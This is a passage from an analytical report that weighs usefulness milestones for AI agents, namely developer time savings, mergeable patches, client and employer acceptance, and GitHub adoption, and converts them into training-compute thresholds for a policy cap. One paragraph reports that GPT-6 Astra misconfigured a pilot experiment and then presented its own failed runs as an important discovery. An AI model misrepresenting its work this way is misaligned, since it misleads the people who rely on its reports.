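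METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

So the models that first reached 50% on SWE-bench Verified and a one-hour time horizon slowed these developers down. One likely reason is that they knew their projects, unlike the people METR times to calculate its horizons. Checking may also have taken longer than the earlier break-even example assumed. If checking takes 60% as long as doing the task, the break-even horizon rises to 98 minutes, which is beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But these developers needed help least, and the same models might have helped a newcomer to their projects.

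METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Weighting the two groups by their precision gives a combined saving of about 6%, with an interval that still includes zero.

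The true saving was probably larger, because METR could no longer get a fair sample. More developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, so the trial tended to miss those who expected the most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on one task while an agent ran on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

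METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the speed-up from recent models as material. If that is right, agents began to save experienced developers time sometime between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. The speed-up can't be attributed to a single model, because the developers used a variety of tools. Training compute for the models of those months ranges from a guessed 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 to a guessed 2 to 5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the calibration point is uncertain by a factor of ten.

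Later evidence shows larger savings but doesn't help date the milestone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed more to the acceleration in late 2025.

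Researchers can avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by comparing two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were assigned at random to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody could hold back a task, since there was only one. However, because no group worked without AI, this design can show how much better one model is than another but not when AI first became worth using.

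Time saved is also not quite the same as usefulness. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The two can differ because having an agent can change the work itself. In the second trial, some developers chose different kinds of task when they had an agent, and some said the quality of the code or the amount of testing and documentation changed too.

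### Patches that a maintainer would merge

A maintainer who merges a patch adds it to the project and is responsible for it afterwards. Passing the tests isn't enough, because tests don't show whether code is readable, documented or consistent with the rest of the project. In March 2026, METR published a study which concluded that many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests would not be merged.

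The effect on the calibration point depends on what share of the passing patches maintainers would merge. Suppose the milestone is an agent that produces a mergeable patch for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Score | Share of passing patches that must be mergeable | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 53% | 94% | About 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 78% | 3.4 × 10^25 |
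| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 69% | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 62% | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 |

If "many" means more than 6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passing patches, that model no longer qualifies, and the milestone moves from November 2024 to February 2025 at the earliest. The calibration point hardly changes if Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4 is the first to qualify, but rises several-fold if Opus 4.5 is. If maintainers would merge fewer than half of all passing patches, even a model with a perfect score wouldn't qualify.

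This arithmetic slightly underrates the agents. Some of SWE-bench's broken tests reject good patches, which a maintainer might have merged. Maintainers also turn down patches from people, so an agent should need to match the acceptance rate of human contributors rather than reach 100%.

### Work that a client would pay for

A study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work. Experienced office workers gave over 60,000 evaluations of models' work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By 2025 the figure was above 70%.

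By this standard, AI was useful by the spring of 2024 at the latest. The leading models then included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which were trained with between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the standard was low, and Fortune (2026) describes most of the work as minimally sufficient. More importantly, a model can draft a letter or a report from one instruction without acting as an agent, so this is a milestone for Tool AI. A cap set below it would exclude some of the tools the policy is supposed to keep.

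The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole jobs. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from 240 projects, across 23 fields, that clients had paid for on freelance platforms. An agent gets credit only for work of a professional standard. Scale AI reported that the best agent at the launch in late 2025, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720. That is six projects, worth an average of about $290 each. GPT-5 completed 1.7%.

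Most of the failures were clear. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions had quality problems that a client wouldn't accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or unusable files, such as empty folders or videos that stopped early. Six months later, the best agents still succeeded on less than 5% of projects, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%, which is a large improvement, but it still fails on about five projects in six.

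Results are similar for professional tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* sets 50 assignments with 1,789 files of client records, and an agent has to find issues that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Surge AI designed the test, and 50 assignments are too few to rank the top few models reliably. The 95% threshold is also strict, though it may be appropriate for tax returns.

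### Work that an employer would accept

In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested whether the best agents could do a selection of its staff's regular work tasks. They failed all of them. Epoch AI thought people should use this method more often because ordinary benchmarks were all hitting the same limits.

A larger trial followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

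Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two models' work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, where 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Some of the shortfall came from serious mistakes. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

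Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Fable 5.1 has met the employee standard for that task. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the average score will understate how much of the work agents have taken over.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard. Those two models lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so even the models with the best benchmark results don't yet produce work that one small research organisation finds acceptable.

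The same month, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This suggests fast improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than real usefulness.

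These trials also cast doubt on the very low compute figures based on small open-weight models' results on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. In Epoch's October trial, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch may not have tested the same models, but nobody has yet shown that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do work that an employer would accept.

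### From standards to compute

The standards give anything from a usable calibration point to none at all.

| Standard | Met? | When, and by which model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient text, in most cases | Yes | By spring 2024, leading models of the time | 1.6 to 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Saves experienced developers time | Probably | Mid-2025 to February 2026, no single model | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
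| Mergeable patches for half of SWE-bench Verified | Unclear | February 2025 at the earliest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or later | 3.4 × 10^25 or more |
| Half of freelance projects done to a paid standard | No | Best result 16.1%, Claude Fable 5 | Lower bound only |
| Matches an employee across a range of tasks | No | Best result 65% of requirements, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Lower bound only |

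Developers have not disclosed the training compute of the models in the last two rows, so even the lower bound is partly a guess. Grok 4.7 passed 5% of attempts on Surge AI's tax assignments. If xAI used at least as much compute for it as for Grok 4, then about 5 × 10^26 FLOP has not been enough for dependable professional work. If the calibration point is above that level, a tenfold safety margin would put the cap above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would allow Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably GPT-5.

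That bound is not firm, because it reflects what developers have so far achieved with a given amount of compute. A better-trained model could match Epoch's staff with less compute than some of the models that failed, much as GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less.

Waiting to find out would be risky for a government that wants to exclude capable agents. Epoch's tasks include designing research, and METR chose its judgment tasks because they are relevant to automating AI research. An agent that could do such work as well as the staff do might also help build more dangerous systems, so a milestone at that level would leave little or no gap between useful agents and dangerous ones.

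### Whose acceptance counts

Acceptance depends on who is judging, what the work is and how much it costs. Over the same period, AI saved METR's returning developers 18% of their time and its newly recruited ones 4%, although the difference could be due to chance. Fortune reports that success rates in Mertens and colleagues' data were lower for legal and IT work than for the text-based parts of construction and maintenance jobs. A regulator who surveyed builders could therefore date the milestone earlier than one who surveyed lawyers.

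Price can matter as much as quality. Suppose a freelancer charges $290 for a project, and running an agent and checking its work costs $30. If the client can reliably spot a failure, trying the agent first saves money on average whenever its chance of success is above about 10%. Fable 5's 16.1% would meet that threshold. If running and checking cost $60, the threshold would be about 21%, and trying the same agent first would lose money on average.

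These problems make a legal definition hard to write, but acceptance may still be the right thing to measure. A tool's usefulness depends on who uses it, for what job, and at what price. Benchmark results depend on these things too, but whoever picked the tasks has already decided them.

A regulator could openly define the test, for example as whether agents save time for experienced programmers on ordinary tasks in their own projects, at the prices AI developers charge. METR's trials came close to testing this. Their weakness as a basis for law is that they are hard to repeat, since fewer and fewer programmers will agree to work without AI. Dating the milestone with a new trial would also be hard, because the trial would have to give the old models to people who have since got used to better ones.

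The refusals are some evidence that AI tools are useful. If a developer turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI, the help is worth at least that much to them. METR also asked programmers directly in a survey what they would accept in return for giving up their AI tools. Still, the developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, when their tasks took 19% longer with it.

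## Milestone 5: adoption of coding agents

Some of METR's developers turned down paid work rather than do it without AI. Adoption figures record similar choices by far more people, who pay for a coding agent, keep instructions for it in their projects and let it write their code. Measuring adoption doesn't require designing a test or persuading programmers to give up their tools.

### What counts as adopting an agent

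Programmers used AI well before they had agents. An autocomplete tool suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. A chatbot writes a piece of code on request, and the programmer pastes it into the project. A coding agent carries out a whole task. It can look for a bug, edit several files, run the tests, respond to any failures and return a finished change.

Statistics on "AI-written code" often mix agents with other AI tools. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) mentions CodeCompose, an autocomplete tool that wrote 8% of the code at Meta. Chat is also far more common than delegating work to agents, at least outside software companies. Of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. A milestone worded as "most people in the field use AI" would therefore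 mark when Tool AI became widespread.

There are five common measures of adoption, and each has a different weakness.

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | A company thought an agent was ready to offer | The company picks the date |
| Revenue | Customers think the product is worth its price | Mixes agents with other products |
| Traces in public code | Programmers let an agent into real projects | Misses hidden use and private code |
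| Surveys | Use that leaves no trace | Relies on what people say, and "use" is vague |
| Share of a company's code | How far programmers depend on agents | The company chooses what to count |

### From research preview to daily tool

Anthropic released Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement, described it as a "limited research preview" that let developers delegate substantial engineering tasks from the command line. General release followed in May 2025, alongside Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI launched its Codex agent the same month. There was little adoption before these releases. Robbes and colleagues included 2024 in an early version of their analysis but dropped it because they found almost no agents in use that year.

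Programmers commonly say that agents began to work reliably around the end of 2025. Such memories are weak evidence, but they fit data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. One employee said in May 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Even so, many staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025, so they seem to have started handing over the work before the agent matched them at it.

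Anthropic's revenue also grew, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. By July its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, and it had told investors that 6,000 customers spent $100,000 or more annually, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. These totals cover every use of Claude, including ordinary chat, so a revenue milestone for agents would need separate figures for each product. It is also hard to see why any particular sum should mark the start of usefulness.

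### Agent traces on GitHub

Unlike autocomplete, agents often leave marks on a finished program. Programmers save their changes to a project in batches called commits, each with a record of its author, and Claude Code can list itself as a co-author. Many projects also contain a file, with a name like CLAUDE.md, of notes for the agent on how the code is organised and how to run the tests. Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 such marks for 63 agents, including file names, author names and labels on proposed changes, and then searched GitHub for them.

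1. They selected active public projects with at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and left out copies of other projects. After some failed downloads and exclusions, they had 128,018 projects.
2. They searched each project's files for agent instructions and settings. They also searched the list of files that its programmers had chosen to keep out of the public copy.
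3. They searched the commits and proposed changes since January 2025 for signs of an agent.
4. They checked about 400 flagged items of each kind by hand. No more than about 1% were clear mistakes, and about 3% were borderline.

On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects had agent files. Of the rest, 11.51% had commits by an agent, which brings the total to 22.2%. The team also calculated a high estimate of 28.66% to allow for undetected use. Only about two thirds of the projects with agent files had detectable agent commits. If ag

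commits are equally hard to detect in projects without such files, the true number of adopters among those projects is about one and a half times the number found.

Two related papers let readers follow the trend. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), from the same team, gives an estimate for October 2025. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the search in April 2026 and added projects started since the end of August 2025.

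| Date | Projects | Share with agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Established | 15 to 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 established | 22.2 to 28.7% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 established | 26.5 to 32.9% |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 new | 71.8 to 76.2% |

By the low estimate, adoption in established projects grew by about 1.7 percentage points a month up to February and about 3 points a month afterward. These numbers all come from one team and one method, so they share any errors. Robbes and colleagues also describe AIDev, a separate dataset by Li and colleagues, which shows a sharp rise in changes proposed by five agents, including Codex and Claude Code.

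Having a trace is a low bar, because one instruction file is enough. Among the established projects that had adopted agents, 31.5% had no detectable agent commits, while agents contributed to more than a fifth of all commits in 21.1%. Among new projects, the latter figure was 41.2%. But the new projects aren't typical of software in general, because many are tools for building or running AI agents. An agent also makes it easier to reach 100 commits within a few months, so the entry requirements probably favour projects that use one.

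Coding agents' share of commits is much smaller than the share of projects that use them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude Code at 4.5% of public GitHub commits in June 2026, or 2.6 million a week. Anthropic puts GitHub's total in mid-2026 at 275 million commits a week, presumably including private projects, and 2.6 million is just under 1% of that. A law with a threshold of, for example, 5% of commits would have to specify which commits to include and whether a two-line fix counts as much as a new feature. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone, so agents' share of commits understates their share of code.

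The counts are also too low because they miss much of the use. Programmers can turn off the co-author line in Claude Code's settings or keep the instruction files on their own machines, and the commits then look like human work. Studies of public projects also exclude code inside companies. An undercount makes the milestone appear later than it was. The leading models of later months had probably taken more compute to train, so the resulting cap would be too loose.

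### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic can see its own private code, so its figures avoid part of this problem. Before Claude Code's preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code. The stricter count is probably somewhat low, because the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

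Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If "contributions" doesn't mean the same as merged lines, some of the rise since May may come from a change in the counting. The same doubt applies to the filing's claim that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic had put the increase for the typical engineer at 8 times in the second quarter, and said even that almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

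Writing code is only part of AI research, and Claude's share of the whole is much smaller. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work, meaning that it does large parts under close human direction.

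The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own Claude models, which were in effect assessing themselves. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily repeat the exercise. Code share is the better of the two measures for a milestone, because lines of code are at least definite units to count. An agent can also be very useful long before it leads a quarter of a laboratory's research.

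Half is a natural threshold for code share. Anthropic's figures rise from 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026. A straight line between them passes 50% in late November 2025. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies more often follow, passes it in early January 2026. With only two data points, either estimate could be off by months. A count that included scripts and experiments would probably give an earlier date.

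### Why adoption lags behind capability

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2024. Claude Code appeared about three months later, and agents reached a fifth of established GitHub projects roughly a year after that result. In ShiftMag's *Gian Segato, Anthropic*, a data science manager at Anthropic calls AI products a "lagging indicator" of progress.

Part of the delay is due to the interface. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although the models improved greatly. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to copy. Better models arrived at the same time, so the interface doesn't explain the whole increase. But a model capable of working as an agent was of little use as one until someone built the software it needed.

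Habit probably matters too. In April 2026 the same agents were available to every project on GitHub, yet the low estimates of adoption were 72% for new projects and 26% for established ones. Even allowing for the unusual mix of new projects, the agents' abilities don't easily explain that difference. An established project has settled ways of working and several people who must agree to change them. Although all the social scientists surveyed could have used the same models, researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and twice as many researchers with typically male names used them as those with typically female names.

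Employers also influence the figures. A company may forbid its staff to send code to an outside supplier or order everyone to use an agent, and either policy changes adoption even if the model stays the same. Price also affects adoption. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported in a story summarised by Willison that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. The most widely used agent at a given date may therefore run on a model much less capable than the best available.

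Adoption of coding agents can level off while their capability keeps rising, because people can't check the work any faster. Even Anthropic, a keen adopter, found that human review became a bottleneck once agents were producing a lot of code.

### Do people pay only for what works?

The argument for using adoption is that customers test a product on their own work, at their own expense, and stop paying if it fails. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, but would find it much harder to fool hundreds of thousands of programmers for a year. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, about half a working week, which is too much to put down to curiosity. It also analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people and found that the value of a typical task, judged against freelance job adverts, rose by about 25% between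 October 2025 and April 2026.

The argument is weaker for early adoption. People buy things to try them, and companies buy them because their competitors have. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The 20-hour average also leaves out everyone who tried the tool and gave up. Sustained use by people who could easily stop is better evidence than sales or sign-ups, but it takes months to accumulate, so a regulator who wants a well-tested date has to accept a later one.

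Adoption is also easier to hide than to fake. A developer that wanted to delay a milestone could make its agent leave no trace by default, which would lower the GitHub counts without reducing use. A legal definition would therefore need usage records from the agents' developers.

### From adoption to training compute

The dates below for the GitHub milestone assume steady growth between the October and February estimates. On that assumption, the high estimate passes 20% in late October 2025 and the low estimate in mid-January 2026.

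| Definition | Date | Leading models in use | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial product, as a preview | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| First commercial product, on general release | May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 5.0 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Agent traces in 20% of established public projects | October 2025 to January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then Claude Opus 4.5 | No figure for Sonnet 4.5, perhaps 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 2 to 5 × 10^26 for Opus 4.5 |
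| Claude Code in 4.5% of public commits | By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and other models | Undisclosed |
| Most of the code at a leading laboratory | Around the end of 2025 | Probably Claude Opus 4.5 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 |

The first two rows have the clearest dates but, like the launch of computer use, are poor evidence of usefulness. Another coding agent, Cognition's Devin, was on the market by the end of 2024, before Claude Code, but it is hard to trace to a single model. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot, which had started with autocomplete and chat, were adding agent features around when Claude Code appeared.

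In the later rows, it is hard to tell which model did the work. A co-author line that names Claude doesn't necessarily identify the version, and an AGENTS.md instruction file can be read by dozens of agents. Some products let users switch between models from several companies. Laboratory staff may also be using a model that isn't public. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. For the same reasons, adoption data can't be used to find a lowest crossing. Small open-weight models may be doing a good deal of useful programming, but the GitHub studies count projects by agent, and an agent's name is little guide to the size of the model it uses.

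The GitHub figures are also cumulative. A project that added a CLAUDE.md file in March 2025 still counts as an adopter in February 2026, even if its programmers first tried an agent because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Matching the date when the share reached 20% to the newest model therefore credits Opus 4.5 with users who adopted agents because of earlier models, and it raises the calibration point several-fold.

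The date when adoption took off is a better milestone. Robbes and colleagues observed rapid growth from March 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude Code preview. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a calibration point of about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to those from a 50% score on SWE-bench Verified and a one-hour time horizon. The launch of a convenient new product must have caused some of the growth, and the first adopters were presumably enthusiasts. But the take-off date depends much less than later adoption dates on how quickly habits and company policies changed, and it identifies a model whose training compute outsiders have been able to estimate.

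## How the calibration point moves with the milestone

The calibration point could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of more than a thousandfold, depending on the milestone and how a regulator reads it. Disagreement about what "useful" means explains little of this range, and much more depends on whether the regulator picks the first model to reach the milestone or the one that reached it with the least compute.

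### The milestones side by side

The lowest crossings are those known by late 2026. The last column rates the compute figures rather than the dates.

| Measure | Threshold | First crossing | Training compute of the first (FLOP) | Lowest known crossing (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified | 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 3 to 4.5 × 10^23 | Fair |
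| Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified | 70%, released model, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 3 to 4.5 × 10^23 | Low for the first, fair for the lowest |
| Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified | 80%, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 | MiniMax-M2.5, 1.7 × 10^24 plus post-training | Very low for the first, fair for the lowest |
| Computer use | First product | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not applicable | Fair |
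| Computer use on OSWorld | Human score, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Holo3-35B-A3B, perhaps 3 to 7 × 10^23 | Low for the lowest |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Unknown | Fair |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Unknown | Very low |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | None |
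| Work that people accept | Saves experienced programmers time | No single model, mid-2025 to February 2026 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | Unknown | Very low |
| Work that people accept | Half of freelance projects | Not yet crossed | None | None | None |
| Adoption of coding agents | Take-off on GitHub | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Not traceable | Fair |
| Adoption of coding agents | Traces in 20% of established projects | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, October 2025 to January 2026 | Perhaps 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | Not traceable | Very low |

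The figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next is firmer than the earlier guess because the size of its main training run is public. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 3 billion active parameters and 15 trillion pre-training tokens for the base model, which comes to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team then trained the model on "trillions of tokens" more, mostly code and web text. Each extra trillion tokens adds 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so 2 to 10 trillion would bring the total to between 3.1 and 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning.

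Cost gives a rough check on the direct count. Alibaba Cloud puts the base model's compute cost at 9.3% of Qwen3-32B's. If Qwen3-32B was trained on all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3 training data, 9.3% of its compute is 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the direct count. The two figures are compatible, because mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently, which would raise the cost without raising the FLOP.

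MiniMax-M2.5 has the lowest known training compute of any model that has crossed 80%, below the estimate for Qwen 3.8 27B. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives 9.8 billion active parameters and 29.2 trillion training tokens for the original M2, which implies 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and describes M2.5 as a later stage of the same model. The blogger mlabonne (2026) reports that M2.5 scored 80.2% in February 2026. The FLOP figure excludes MiniMax's extensive reinforcement learning, so the full total is higher by an unknown amount.

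The first crossings by single models with published estimates range only from 3.4 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 1.5. Including Claude Opus 4, which came out alongside the general release of Claude Code, would extend the range to 1.5 × 10^26, a factor of about 4. With the guess for Opus 4.5 included, the spread is up to a factor of 15. The lowest crossings differ by a factor of about 6. In rows with both figures, the first crossing took between 80 and 300 times as much compute as the lowest.

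The agreement among first crossings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading American models from GPT-4 to Grok 4 were all trained with between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Any milestone that one of them was first to cross would have given an answer within that thirtyfold range, whatever it measured.

Choosing a milestone mostly means choosing a date. A milestone crossed in late 2024 or early 2025 makes one of the Claude Sonnet models the calibration point, and one crossed in late 2025 makes it Opus 4.5. Milestones crossed later will tend to give higher compute figures because training runs are growing. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

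The calibration point also depends on which company reaches the milestone first. DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3 all appeared in early 2025. They scored 139.3, 141.6 and 138.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. (The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8.) Their training compute was 3.6 × 10^24, 3.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, each roughly ten times the one before. Anthropic had put the most work into coding and came first on several milestones. If xAI had put the most work into coding instead, the calibration point for the same milestones might have been more than ten times as high.

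### Five sources of movement

Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others as fixed as the data allow.

| Choice | Comparison | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 50% on SWE-bench Verified, first computer-use product, one-hour horizon or adoption take-off | Under 1.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Strictness | 50% or 80% on SWE-bench Verified | 6 to 14 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| First or lowest crossing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Qwen3-Coder-Next, both at 50% | 80 to 120 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
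| Date of measurement | Lowest crossing of 70% as of December 2025 or March 2026 | 7 to 11 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Counting rule | Qwen3-Coder-Next without or with its teacher model | 8 to 12 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The factors overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. On the day a model first crosses a milestone, that model is both the first and the lowest crossing. The gap between the two grows over time, so the third and fourth rows partly measure the same thing.

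The first row compares milestones of middling difficulty, which all lead to Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing the one-hour horizon with human parity on OSWorld would give a larger factor, 6 to 15 if Claude Opus 4.6 took as much compute as the guess for Opus 4.5. But parity came a year later, and most of the difference is the same jump between model generations that appears in the strictness row. On current evidence, the milestone itself changes the training compute at the first crossing by about one order of magnitude at most. This limit may not hold for milestones that no model has yet met.

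Using different tasks can change which model reaches the milestone first, even when the definition stays the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to unusual machine-learning problems and estimates a horizon of 1.1 hours for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. That would put the one-hour crossing 11 months earlier, at a model with about half the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The confidence interval, from 16 minutes to 2.3 hours, is too wide to settle which model was first.

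To show the effect of the measurement date, the table compares DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025 and trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Different companies made the two models, so the drop in compute also reflects differences in methods and priorities. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because both of its models come from Alibaba. The new model had about a third as many active parameters as its predecessor and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so it used about a ninth of the compute. It scored higher on 8 of 14 benchmarks and was at most 2.6 points behind on the others.

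That is close to a tenfold saving in one generation. However, these tests used base models, which had not yet had the post-training that makes a good agent. The benchmark closest to agentic work measured how similar a model's patch was to the human-written one, without running the model's patch.

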